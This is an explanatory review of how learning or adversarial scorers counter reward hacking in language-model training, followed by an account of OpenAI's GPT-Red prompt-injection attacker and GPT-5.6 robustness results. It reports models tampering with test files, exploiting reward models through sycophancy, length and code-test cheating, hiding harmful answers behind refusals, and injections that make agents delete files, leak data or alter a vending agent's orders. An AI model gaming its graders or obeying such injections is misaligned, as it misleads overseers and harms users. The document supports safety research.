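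The checker never learns either, yet training against it scored only half a point below Cooper on each model. On VerifyBench the checker was less accurate overall than the reward model, at 79.9% against 89.4%, but it accepted only 15 of 549 wrong responses. Most of its errors were rejections of correct responses, which a model can't exploit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that updates can fix an exploitable reward model, but weak evidence that a learning scorer beats a fixed one that is hard to fool.

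The reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench, a fixed benchmark, stayed around 89.7% throughout Cooper's training, even though the updates stopped the exploitation. A judge's benchmark score therefore may not show whether a model in training could exploit that judge.

Cooper's wrong examples come from the assistant model, not from the exploits that the trained model finds. Using the trained model's own rejected responses would be risky, because 28% of the responses that the checker rejected on VerifyBench were correct. But an exploit that looks nothing like a correct solution with a changed ending may never appear among the wrong examples.

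### Human demonstrations behind a verifier

A discriminator can also supplement a verifier instead of replacing it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, call their version of this VARL. Its reward is

R = 1[correct] · D(φ(y), x)

The first factor is 1 if the output y passes the verifier and 0 otherwise. The second is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that y is a demonstration rather than an output of the model. The function φ selects what the discriminator receives as input, for instance the final code without the reasoning. D affects the reward only for outputs that pass, so it is trained only on those.

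In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B repaired faulty programs from coding contests, with unit tests as the verifier and human repairs as the demonstrations. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the changes about as small as those people made. Training on the unit tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the model rewrote programs from scratch. Training only on the score from the discriminator, which learned from the human repairs, kept the changes small but didn't improve accuracy.

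In another experiment, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then return both its solution and the file that tests it. The training reward came from running the returned test file, so the model could pass by altering it. The demonstrations came from another language model, o4-mini, and 10% of them tampered with the test. When trained on this reward alone, the model abandoned the arithmetic and rewrote the test. Adding a KL penalty left the tampering rate above 96%. VARL reduced tampering to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%.

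Under VARL, tampering rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggest that once tampering became common, the discriminator began to treat it as a sign of generated output.

### Chords from existing songs

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) train a model to accompany a melody with chords in real time. Frozen reward models rate how well its chords fit the melody, but it can exploit them by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost anything. To discourage this, they add a discriminator that distinguishes the model's chord sequences from those of pop and folk songs, stored as symbols rather than audio. The model receives an extra reward of −log(1 − D(y)), which increases with D(y), the probability the discriminator assigns to the sequence y being real.

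Over three training runs, the discriminator raised a diversity score, roughly the effective number of distinct chord patterns, from 20.9 to 25.5. The songs themselves scored 27.9. The melody note also belonged to the chord slightly more often, 49.7% of the time compared with 47.7%. Twelve experienced musicians rated the new system higher than an earlier one for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. The two systems also differed in their training data and a bonus for randomness, so the ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

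The discriminator did not close every loophole. The full reward also includes fixed rules against faults such as invalid output and long silences. When Wu and colleagues removed those rules, the model exploited the remaining rewards by producing invalid sequences, even though no real song contains them. Wu and colleagues did not test a frozen discriminator, so their experiment shows the value of adding a discriminator but not how much of that value comes from the discriminator's continued learning.

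### The work of keeping the scorer in balance

Each of these systems needs preparation or restraint to keep the scorer useful.

| System | Preparation | Limit on the scorer's updates | Use of older outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | One epoch of warm-up for student and discriminator | None | None |
| Cooper | Reward model trains beforehand on 58,700 labelled examples | Skips questions without a valid pair | None |
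| VARL | Discriminator trains alone for 20 steps | Updates only when its accuracy on the newest outputs is below 80% | Half of each batch comes from a sample of all earlier outputs that passed |
| Live music | One discriminator update per five policy updates for 200 steps | Afterwards, updates only when its recent average reward exceeds 1 | None |

In the music experiment, the limit allowed only 67 discriminator updates during 1,000 updates of the accompanist, and only 27 of those came after the first 200 steps. An average reward of 1 corresponds to a D of about 0.63, so the limit held back updates until the discriminator was misclassifying the accompanist's output more often than not.

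These limits need not contradict the GAN proofs, which require a discriminator near its optimum. The proofs assume that the generator can follow the discriminator's gradient, whereas a language model learns only from differences between the scores of its own outputs. If the discriminator easily recognises all of those outputs as generated, its scores may give little information about which one is better. Chi and colleagues found signs of this when they at least doubled the discriminator's size. With a 7B discriminator instead of a 3B one, the 3B student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7B student scored 49.0, slightly worse than after ordinary fine-tuning.

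Chi and colleagues also tried the original GAN loss, which trains the discriminator to classify each response separately. With this loss, the 3B student scored 47.9, a point lower than with the paired loss. The paired loss depends only on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the discriminator doesn't need to learn how hard each prompt is.

Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their engineering work reduced VARL's instability but did not eliminate it. In a story-writing experiment, a discriminator that read whole stories learned to rely on their length, and the length of the model's stories then swung widely during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone made training steadier. A scorer that learns can therefore pick up an irrelevant cue and train the generator to optimize for it, so its designers still have to choose what input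 it receives.

### Why "real or generated" cannot teach harmfulness

In GAD, VARL and the music system, the discriminator's labels record only where a text came from. Training with such labels can reward harmful output.

Suppose a developer trains a discriminator to tell a defender's replies from those in a reference set, and 1% of the defender's replies are harmful, compared with 2% of the reference replies. The optimal discriminator would give a harmful reply a score of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.01) ≈ 0.67 and a harmless one 0.98/(0.98 + 0.99) ≈ 0.50. Training would then reward the defender for becoming more harmful, until 2% of its replies were harmful, as in the reference set.

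VARL's demonstrations had a similar flaw, since 10% of them tampered with the test, but the trained model tampered only 1% of the time. Real discriminators aren't optimal, and this one evidently didn't push the model to reproduce the rare bad examples. A developer couldn't count on the same result if some of the demonstrations were harmful replies.

A reference set with no harmful replies would remove this problem but leave two others. The discriminator would penalise harmful replies, but also safe ones whose wording or approach was missing from the set. The attacker also keeps generating new prompts, which have no reference replies yet. If another model writes those replies, the discriminator can learn only as much about safety as they reflect.

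Placing a harmfulness judge before the discriminator, as VARL does with its verifier, would leave the decision about harm to the judge. The discriminator could still catch exploits that don't resemble careful writing, such as gibberish or the replies that open with a refusal and then comply. It would be much less useful against a harmful answer in ordinary prose.

Such a discriminator may be more useful on the attacker's side. AdvGRPO's attackers kept presenting requests as research for a crime novel, much as the accompanist kept repeating a few chords. A discriminator that compared generated attacks with a varied collection of human jailbreaks would detect the overused framing and lower the reward for using it. None of these experiments tests this on attacks, but the music system and VARL's story-writing experiment both produced more varied output with a discriminator than without one.

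### Labels that the players can influence

Training a scorer to recognize harm requires someone or something to judge the replies themselves. Reusing the scorer's own labels is easiest, but it would entrench the scorer's errors. Suppose the defender writes 100 harmful replies and the scorer labels 10 of them "safe". Retraining on those labels reinforces the 10 mistakes. The defender also gets a higher reward for such replies, so it writes more of them. If they grow to half of its harmful replies, half of the harmful text in the next round of training will be labeled "safe".

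*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learning scorer can improve a model without outside labels, at least on general tasks. A single Qwen3-8B model learns both to answer questions and to write a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to a given question. Training alternates between the two skills every 50 steps. A frozen 1.7B judge scores the answers against the rubric, so the rubric writer is the only part of the scorer that learns.

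The rubric writer earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to score a preferred answer above a worse one. Both answers come from the model's own outputs. One method pairs a current answer with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier and assumes that the later one is better. Another pairs an answer written with a rubric in view with one written without it. A third infers which question an answer seems to address, answers that question, and treats the new answer as worse than the original.

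The trained model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills. Training with rubrics written by GPT-4.1 gave 66.7%, and training with a strong frozen reward model gave 59.7%. A learning scorer can therefore be useful without outside labels.

But EvoLM's first method depends on the model's answers getting better over time, which can't be assumed in safety training. If a defender learns to hide harmful instructions behind an opening refusal, its later replies will be worse than its earlier ones, but the method will label them as better. The rubric writer would then earn a reward for criteria that favour the exploit. Li and colleagues report results on general benchmarks, which don't test whether this would happen against a determined attacker.

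TriPlay-RL is less exposed to this problem because its evaluator learns from the votes of an outside panel of models, which the players can't change. The players can still find text that the panel misjudges. If three panel members each mislabelled 10% of replies independently, their majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time, but if they all made the same errors, it would be wrong 10% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that the errors of safety judges overlapped heavily. The evaluator can learn to judge new kinds of reply, but the fixed panel limits what it can learn about harm.

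### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, keep the main scorer, a reward model, frozen and train a second model to detect when other models exploit it. First, a language model called the Hacker searches for responses that the reward model overrates, and a small network called the Auditor learns to recognise them. The trained Auditor then helps to train a separate model intended for use.

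The Auditor takes the reward model's internal activations for a response, rather than its text, and returns A, the estimated probability that the response is genuine. The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus λ log A, minus a KL penalty. Since log A is strongly negative when the Auditor rates a response as a likely exploit, the Hacker learns to score highly without being detected.

People supply half of the Auditor's labels indirectly. The genuine examples are responses that human raters preferred in the reward model's original training data, after a check against measures specific to the task. The examples of exploitation come from the Hacker, but a high score alone doesn't prove that a response is an exploit. Beigi and colleagues therefore select the Hacker's responses by a suspicion score

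S = (1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred human-rated response, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. It is zero if the Hacker's response doesn't score higher than the preferred one. C measures how closely the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does, within the reward model's activations. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, G is 2. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.2, and the Hacker seems to have improved in the way that people like. If C is 0.2, S is 1.6, and the response is a likely exploit.

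No person has to read the Hacker's output to label it, but the labels depend on the reward model under suspicion, so an original and truly better response could look like an exploit. To check how much this matters, Beigi and colleagues built the negative examples from task measurements instead. The resulting Auditor separated exploits from genuine responses about as well, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.82 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

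Keeping the Hacker and Auditor in balance requires mechanisms like those in the other systems. After a warm-up, the Auditor updates only when the Hacker is evading it. A buffer keeps old exploits that the Auditor still misses, and the Hacker trains against a slowly changing average of past Auditors.

In the second stage, both the reward model and the Auditor stay frozen, and the model in training receives

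R_gated = R · A^γ

where γ sets how severely suspicion cuts the reward. Among responses that the reward model scored about equally highly, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, a response at the first value keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), excessive length and cheating on coding tests. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Retrained reward model" means they retrained the reward model once on the Hacker's outputs and then used it without an Auditor.

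| Training | Sycophancy | Response length in tokens | Cheating on code | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's lead to its checking every response throughout training, whereas retraining is a one-time fix that the model can eventually get around. But the retrained reward model also scores every response, and the Auditor is also frozen in this stage. A more likely explanation is that the Auditor uses information in the activations that the reward model's single score discards, and that it was already trained against a Hacker optimized to evade it. With enough training, a model might still find responses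 that fool both.

The experiments don't cover harmfulness, and the transfer results suggest that an Auditor for it would need its own training. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length detected the other fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from coding exploits reached only 0.55 to 0.62. The method also needs the judge's activations, which are accessible in an openly available judge such as WildGuard-7B but not in GPT-4.1, which AdvGRPO uses.

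### Fixed payoffs or fresh labels

The equilibrium results for red-team training depend on fixed payoffs, but updating the scorer changes them. Players that had reached an equilibrium may no longer be at one after an update.

Even a small drift can matter, because at AdvGame's β of 0.1, changing a score by 0.2 points greatly alters how often the equilibrium defender gives a harmful reply. Adding the scorer as a third player, with its own loss like a GAN's discriminator, could make the game fixed again. But the equilibrium of that game would protect users only if the scorer's loss rewarded correct judgements of harm, which again requires correct labels.

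A scorer that learns also makes the reward curves harder to interpret. Cooper's average reward stayed near 0.5 while the model's accuracy improved, because the scorer changed along with the model. Developers therefore need a fixed test of the scorer itself, such as VerifyBench, which Hong and colleagues used. Such a test can reveal drift, but it can miss loopholes, as the frozen reward model's high score on VerifyBench shows.

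A guarantee about a frozen scorer's verdicts is of little use once a player has found a serious error in the scorer. In the GAD and Cooper comparisons, the trained model found one within a few hundred steps.

A compromise would be to freeze the judge for a few hundred steps at a time, have people label a sample of the latest replies, and retrain the judge before continuing. The players would face fixed payoffs within each period, and the judge could learn about new exploits between periods. Among these experiments, Beigi and colleagues came closest to testing this when they retrained their reward model. Retraining removed much of the sycophancy and cheating, but they did it only once, not repeatedly as training went on, and used the Hacker's outputs instead of fresh human labels.

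Whether this is practical would depend on the number of labels needed. The music system's discriminator updated rarely, but its 67 updates on batches of 384 generated sequences used about 26,000 labels, which the program supplied without human effort. At one minute per reply, people would need about 430 hours to label as many replies for harmfulness. They could reduce the work by reading mainly the replies on which two judges disagree. To catch errors that the judges share, they would also have to read some replies that both judges had passed as safe.

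## A production-scale report

Keeping a harmfulness judge up to date would take many human labels, but developers need fewer if they train on failures that a program can recognise. OpenAI's researchers did this for many of the tasks in *GPT-Red*, which they call the largest documented safety training run for a language model. They trained an attacker, also called GPT-Red, against several defenders that were learning at the same time, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

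GPT-Red mainly writes *prompt injections*, instructions meant to make a model act against the wishes of its developer or user. A direct injection is a user message meant to override the developer's instructions. An indirect injection hides the instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. Most of the defenders' tasks involve tools for browsing, reading email or editing code, so a successful attack often leaves a trace that a program can check.

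### One round of the loop

The attacker starts as a copy of GPT-5.5. Each round then has seven steps:

1. The training program picks an environment, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and a defender. Most environments are ordinary training tasks that the researchers adapted.
2. It picks a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender delete a directory or send simulated private data to an outside address. It also picks the one place where the attacker may write, usually a single tool result or a few unimportant files.
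3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. The program discards the defender's trial responses.
4. Programs and language models check whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender resumes its task from that point.
6. The program scores whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender completed its original task.
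7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attackers in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame submit a prompt without trying it first. To measure how much trying prompts first helps, OpenAI's researchers gave an attacker without red-team training a fixed number of queries to a defender. It succeeded more often when it could revise one attack repeatedly than when it made independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

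### Separate scores for the attack and the task

In Self-RedTeam, WildGuard-7B gives every exchange the same three labels. Each GPT-Red environment has its own test of success, and most score the attacker and defender on different things. The table shows the effect, assuming the attacker earns 1 point for a valid, successful attack and the defender earns 1 point only if it resists the attack and finishes its task.

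| What the defender does after a valid attack | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the injection and finishes the task | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores the injection but stops working | 0 | 0 |
| Writes gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the injection and finishes the task | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the injection and abandons the task | 1 | 0 |

A judge that checks only for harm would give the defender full marks in the second and third rows. Here the defender must also complete the task, so refusing everything is a poor strategy. The attacker also gains nothing from writing gibberish, which was Paulus and colleagues' main worry about zero-sum rewards. The validity check works like the multiplier in EvoSafety.

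These rewards don't cancel, so convergence theorems for zero-sum games wouldn't apply. The direct-injection environments are an exception, since their rewards are often symmetric.

### What a program can verify

Whether a program can replace the judge depends on the goal. *GPT-Red* describes program checks for the direct injections, but not how it scores each kind of indirect attack. The table therefore shows what a program could check in principle.

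| Question | Could a program settle it? | Remaining room for error |
|---|---|---|
| Did the defender delete a simulated file? | Yes, by comparing the files before and after | It may miss equivalent damage, such as overwriting the file |
| Did simulated private data reach an outside address? | Yes, from a record of network requests | The data may be in an altered form |
| Did the defender reveal a secret number? | Mostly, by searching its output | The number may be spelled out or encoded |
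| Did the defender finish the user's task? | For code with tests, but not for a written report | Tests can be too strict or too lax |
| Does the attack look like something a real attacker could have placed there? | Only its position, length and format | Plausibility needs a judge |
| Does an answer break the content policy? | No | The whole verdict depends on a judge |

A checking program can't be persuaded to give a wrong verdict, but the rule it applies can still be wrong. In one environment, the defender's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the program also counted ordinary Chinese text as a violation. The attacker exploited this to earn its reward without making the defender do anything harmful. *GPT-Red* describes exploiting such ambiguous cases as a common trick of its attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that a later version of these environments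 has clearer grading that is harder to exploit.

Such errors are comparatively easy to fix, because a developer can read the rule and correct it. But one of the six direct-injection benchmarks OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 consists of attacks that exploit ambiguity in the instructions or the grading. A higher score on that benchmark could come partly from the model learning which interpretation of the rules the grader uses.

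For requests that break the content policy, the loop returns to a general judge, which uses a rubric to score how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it, so the attacker again has no incentive to expose harmful replies that the rubric underrates. Two filters limit what the attacker can exploit. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and just ask for a translation or similar change. The other rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

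In OpenAI's test of jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of the model, did about as well as GPT-5.5. This doesn't show that the judge was the obstacle, because GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and contributed only prompt injections to GPT-5.6. OpenAI does warn in the system card that the test becomes noisier when the attacker has many attempts, because the grader also has to withstand them all.

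*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, compared a language-model judge with program checks on the same runs. The judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, and the checks counted 15.4%. The gap was much wider for task completion. With no attack present, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of the tasks according to the judge and 37.5% according to executable tests. Some of those tests may be too strict. Still, a defender that a lenient judge rewards for finishing its task could learn to do the task badly, so task completion needs to be scored as carefully as attack success.

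### Whether training was stable

OpenAI's researchers studied stability in controlled runs on direct injections, with a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. The attack success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist the current kind of attack, and rose again when the attacker found a new one. The researchers call this pattern healthy, but two players circling an equilibrium would also produce it.

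Their comparison of saved versions is more convincing. They tested attackers from different points in training against defenders from different points, and later attackers almost always did better against every version of the defender. If the two had only been cycling through the same strategies, some later attackers would have done worse against old defenders. The defender's resistance to held-out direct injections also rose fairly steadily, and it rose faster and ended higher than with a frozen attacker, whether or not that attacker could try its attacks first.

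So the players made real progress, but this doesn't show that they reached an equilibrium, because an attacker that keeps improving against every defender has not settled on a strategy. The evidence also comes from tasks where programs can check most outcomes, and *GPT-Red* reports no comparable results for the rubric-based environments.

### Why the attacker faced several defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same thing in AdvGRPO. OpenAI responded by adding defenders with different weaknesses, so that no single attack worked on all of them and the attacker had to probe each one.

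As evidence, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many of these attacks failed, so the attacker had adapted to its opponents. The test doesn't separate the effect of using several defenders from the effect of training them. The researchers mention that training only the attacker produced narrower attackers, which did worse against unfamiliar models, but they don't publish those results.

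Ma and colleagues' guarantee for population training covers only the mix of models in the game, and GPT-5.6 wasn't among the models that trained with GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*, the company finished training the attacker before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 learned from a fixed attacker. The results show how useful such an attacker is for generating training data, but they don't show what would have happened if GPT-5.6 had taken part in the game.

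### Results on held-out attacks

Much of the testing used scenarios from a public competition in which people tried to inject instructions into AI agents (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios. Against GPT-5.1, it found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human competitors, partly because it could query the defender. GPT-5.5, without any special training, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack and did much better when it could test its attacks first.

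GPT-Red also succeeded against a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation of the agent, GPT-Red attacked the real one and achieved all three of its goals, including changing a price and cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of held-out attack.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, data sets and a whole domain (coding agents) | Resisted more than 50% in every set, and 89% in the best | Not stated as a number |
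| A class of direct injections found by an early version of GPT-Red | Resisted 95.9% | GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% |
| Known attacks through search and function calls | Resisted 91.0% (Sol) | GPT-5.4 resisted 69.7% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded | Higher for each earlier model back to GPT-5.3 |
| Human attacks from the competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error | Not stated |

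The first row is the hardest test. For one of its sets, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that some of the strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time against GPT-5 and less than 23% against GPT-5.6.

The less than 4% figure isn't comparable with the earlier 84%, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. The lower figure is the share of all attempts that worked, so GPT-Red could still break many scenarios by trying repeatedly. The Decoder makes a similar point about attackers who can try hundreds or thousands of times. However, OpenAI ran this test without the extra safeguards that protect its deployed models, so the result overstates how vulnerable the deployed product is.

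GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 but never against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. This favours GPT-5.6 in any comparison with earlier models. A stricter test would be to resume GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 as the opponent and measure how far its success rate recovered.

The results also don't isolate GPT-Red's contribution. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways, and OpenAI hasn't published results for a version trained without these attacks. Earlier models aren't a clean baseline because OpenAI had already begun training on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

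### What outsiders have been able to check

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse, so no outside group can rerun its attacks. The paper also omits much of what a replication would need, including the number of defenders in the final run, which of them were still learning, and the name of the reinforcement-learning algorithm. It doesn't mention a KL penalty either. The researchers describe their validity checks as highly effective based on a qualitative assessment, but they don't give error rates. OpenAI states that the training did not increase over-refusal or reduce general ability, but its announcement gives no figures for either.

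The finished model is easier to test, and one outside comparison is much less favourable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a system card by Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. According to TechFeed, the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

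| Model | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more robust than its predecessor. A single attempt against it succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The observed rate was 20%, which suggests that the successes were concentrated in particular scenarios. Terra, a cheaper version, resisted more attacks than Sol in OpenAI's test of search and function calls (94.6% against 91.0%) but fewer here.

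One possible explanation is that GPT-5.6 learned to resist the kinds of injection that GPT-Red writes more than injections in general. But Anthropic has an interest in the ranking, and comparisons across developers depend on how the attacks were developed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which reports tests of another model with an attacker from Gray Swan, advises caution because that attacker had been trained against Claude models. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 is less exposed to this problem because both come from OpenAI. But it can't rule out a benefit from the method as a whole, because GPT-5.5 had already been trained on attacks by GPT-Red's precursors.

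Some outside evidence suggests that GPT-Red can find real weaknesses. MIT Technology Review reports that an unconnected team developed a very similar version of one of its attacks at about the same time, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that work in its paper. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the magazine that the results looked very promising but that human expertise would remain important. GPT-Red is still weak at attacks that take several conversation turns or use images. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its own test environments, not the probability of a real-world breach, and that independent testing is still needed.
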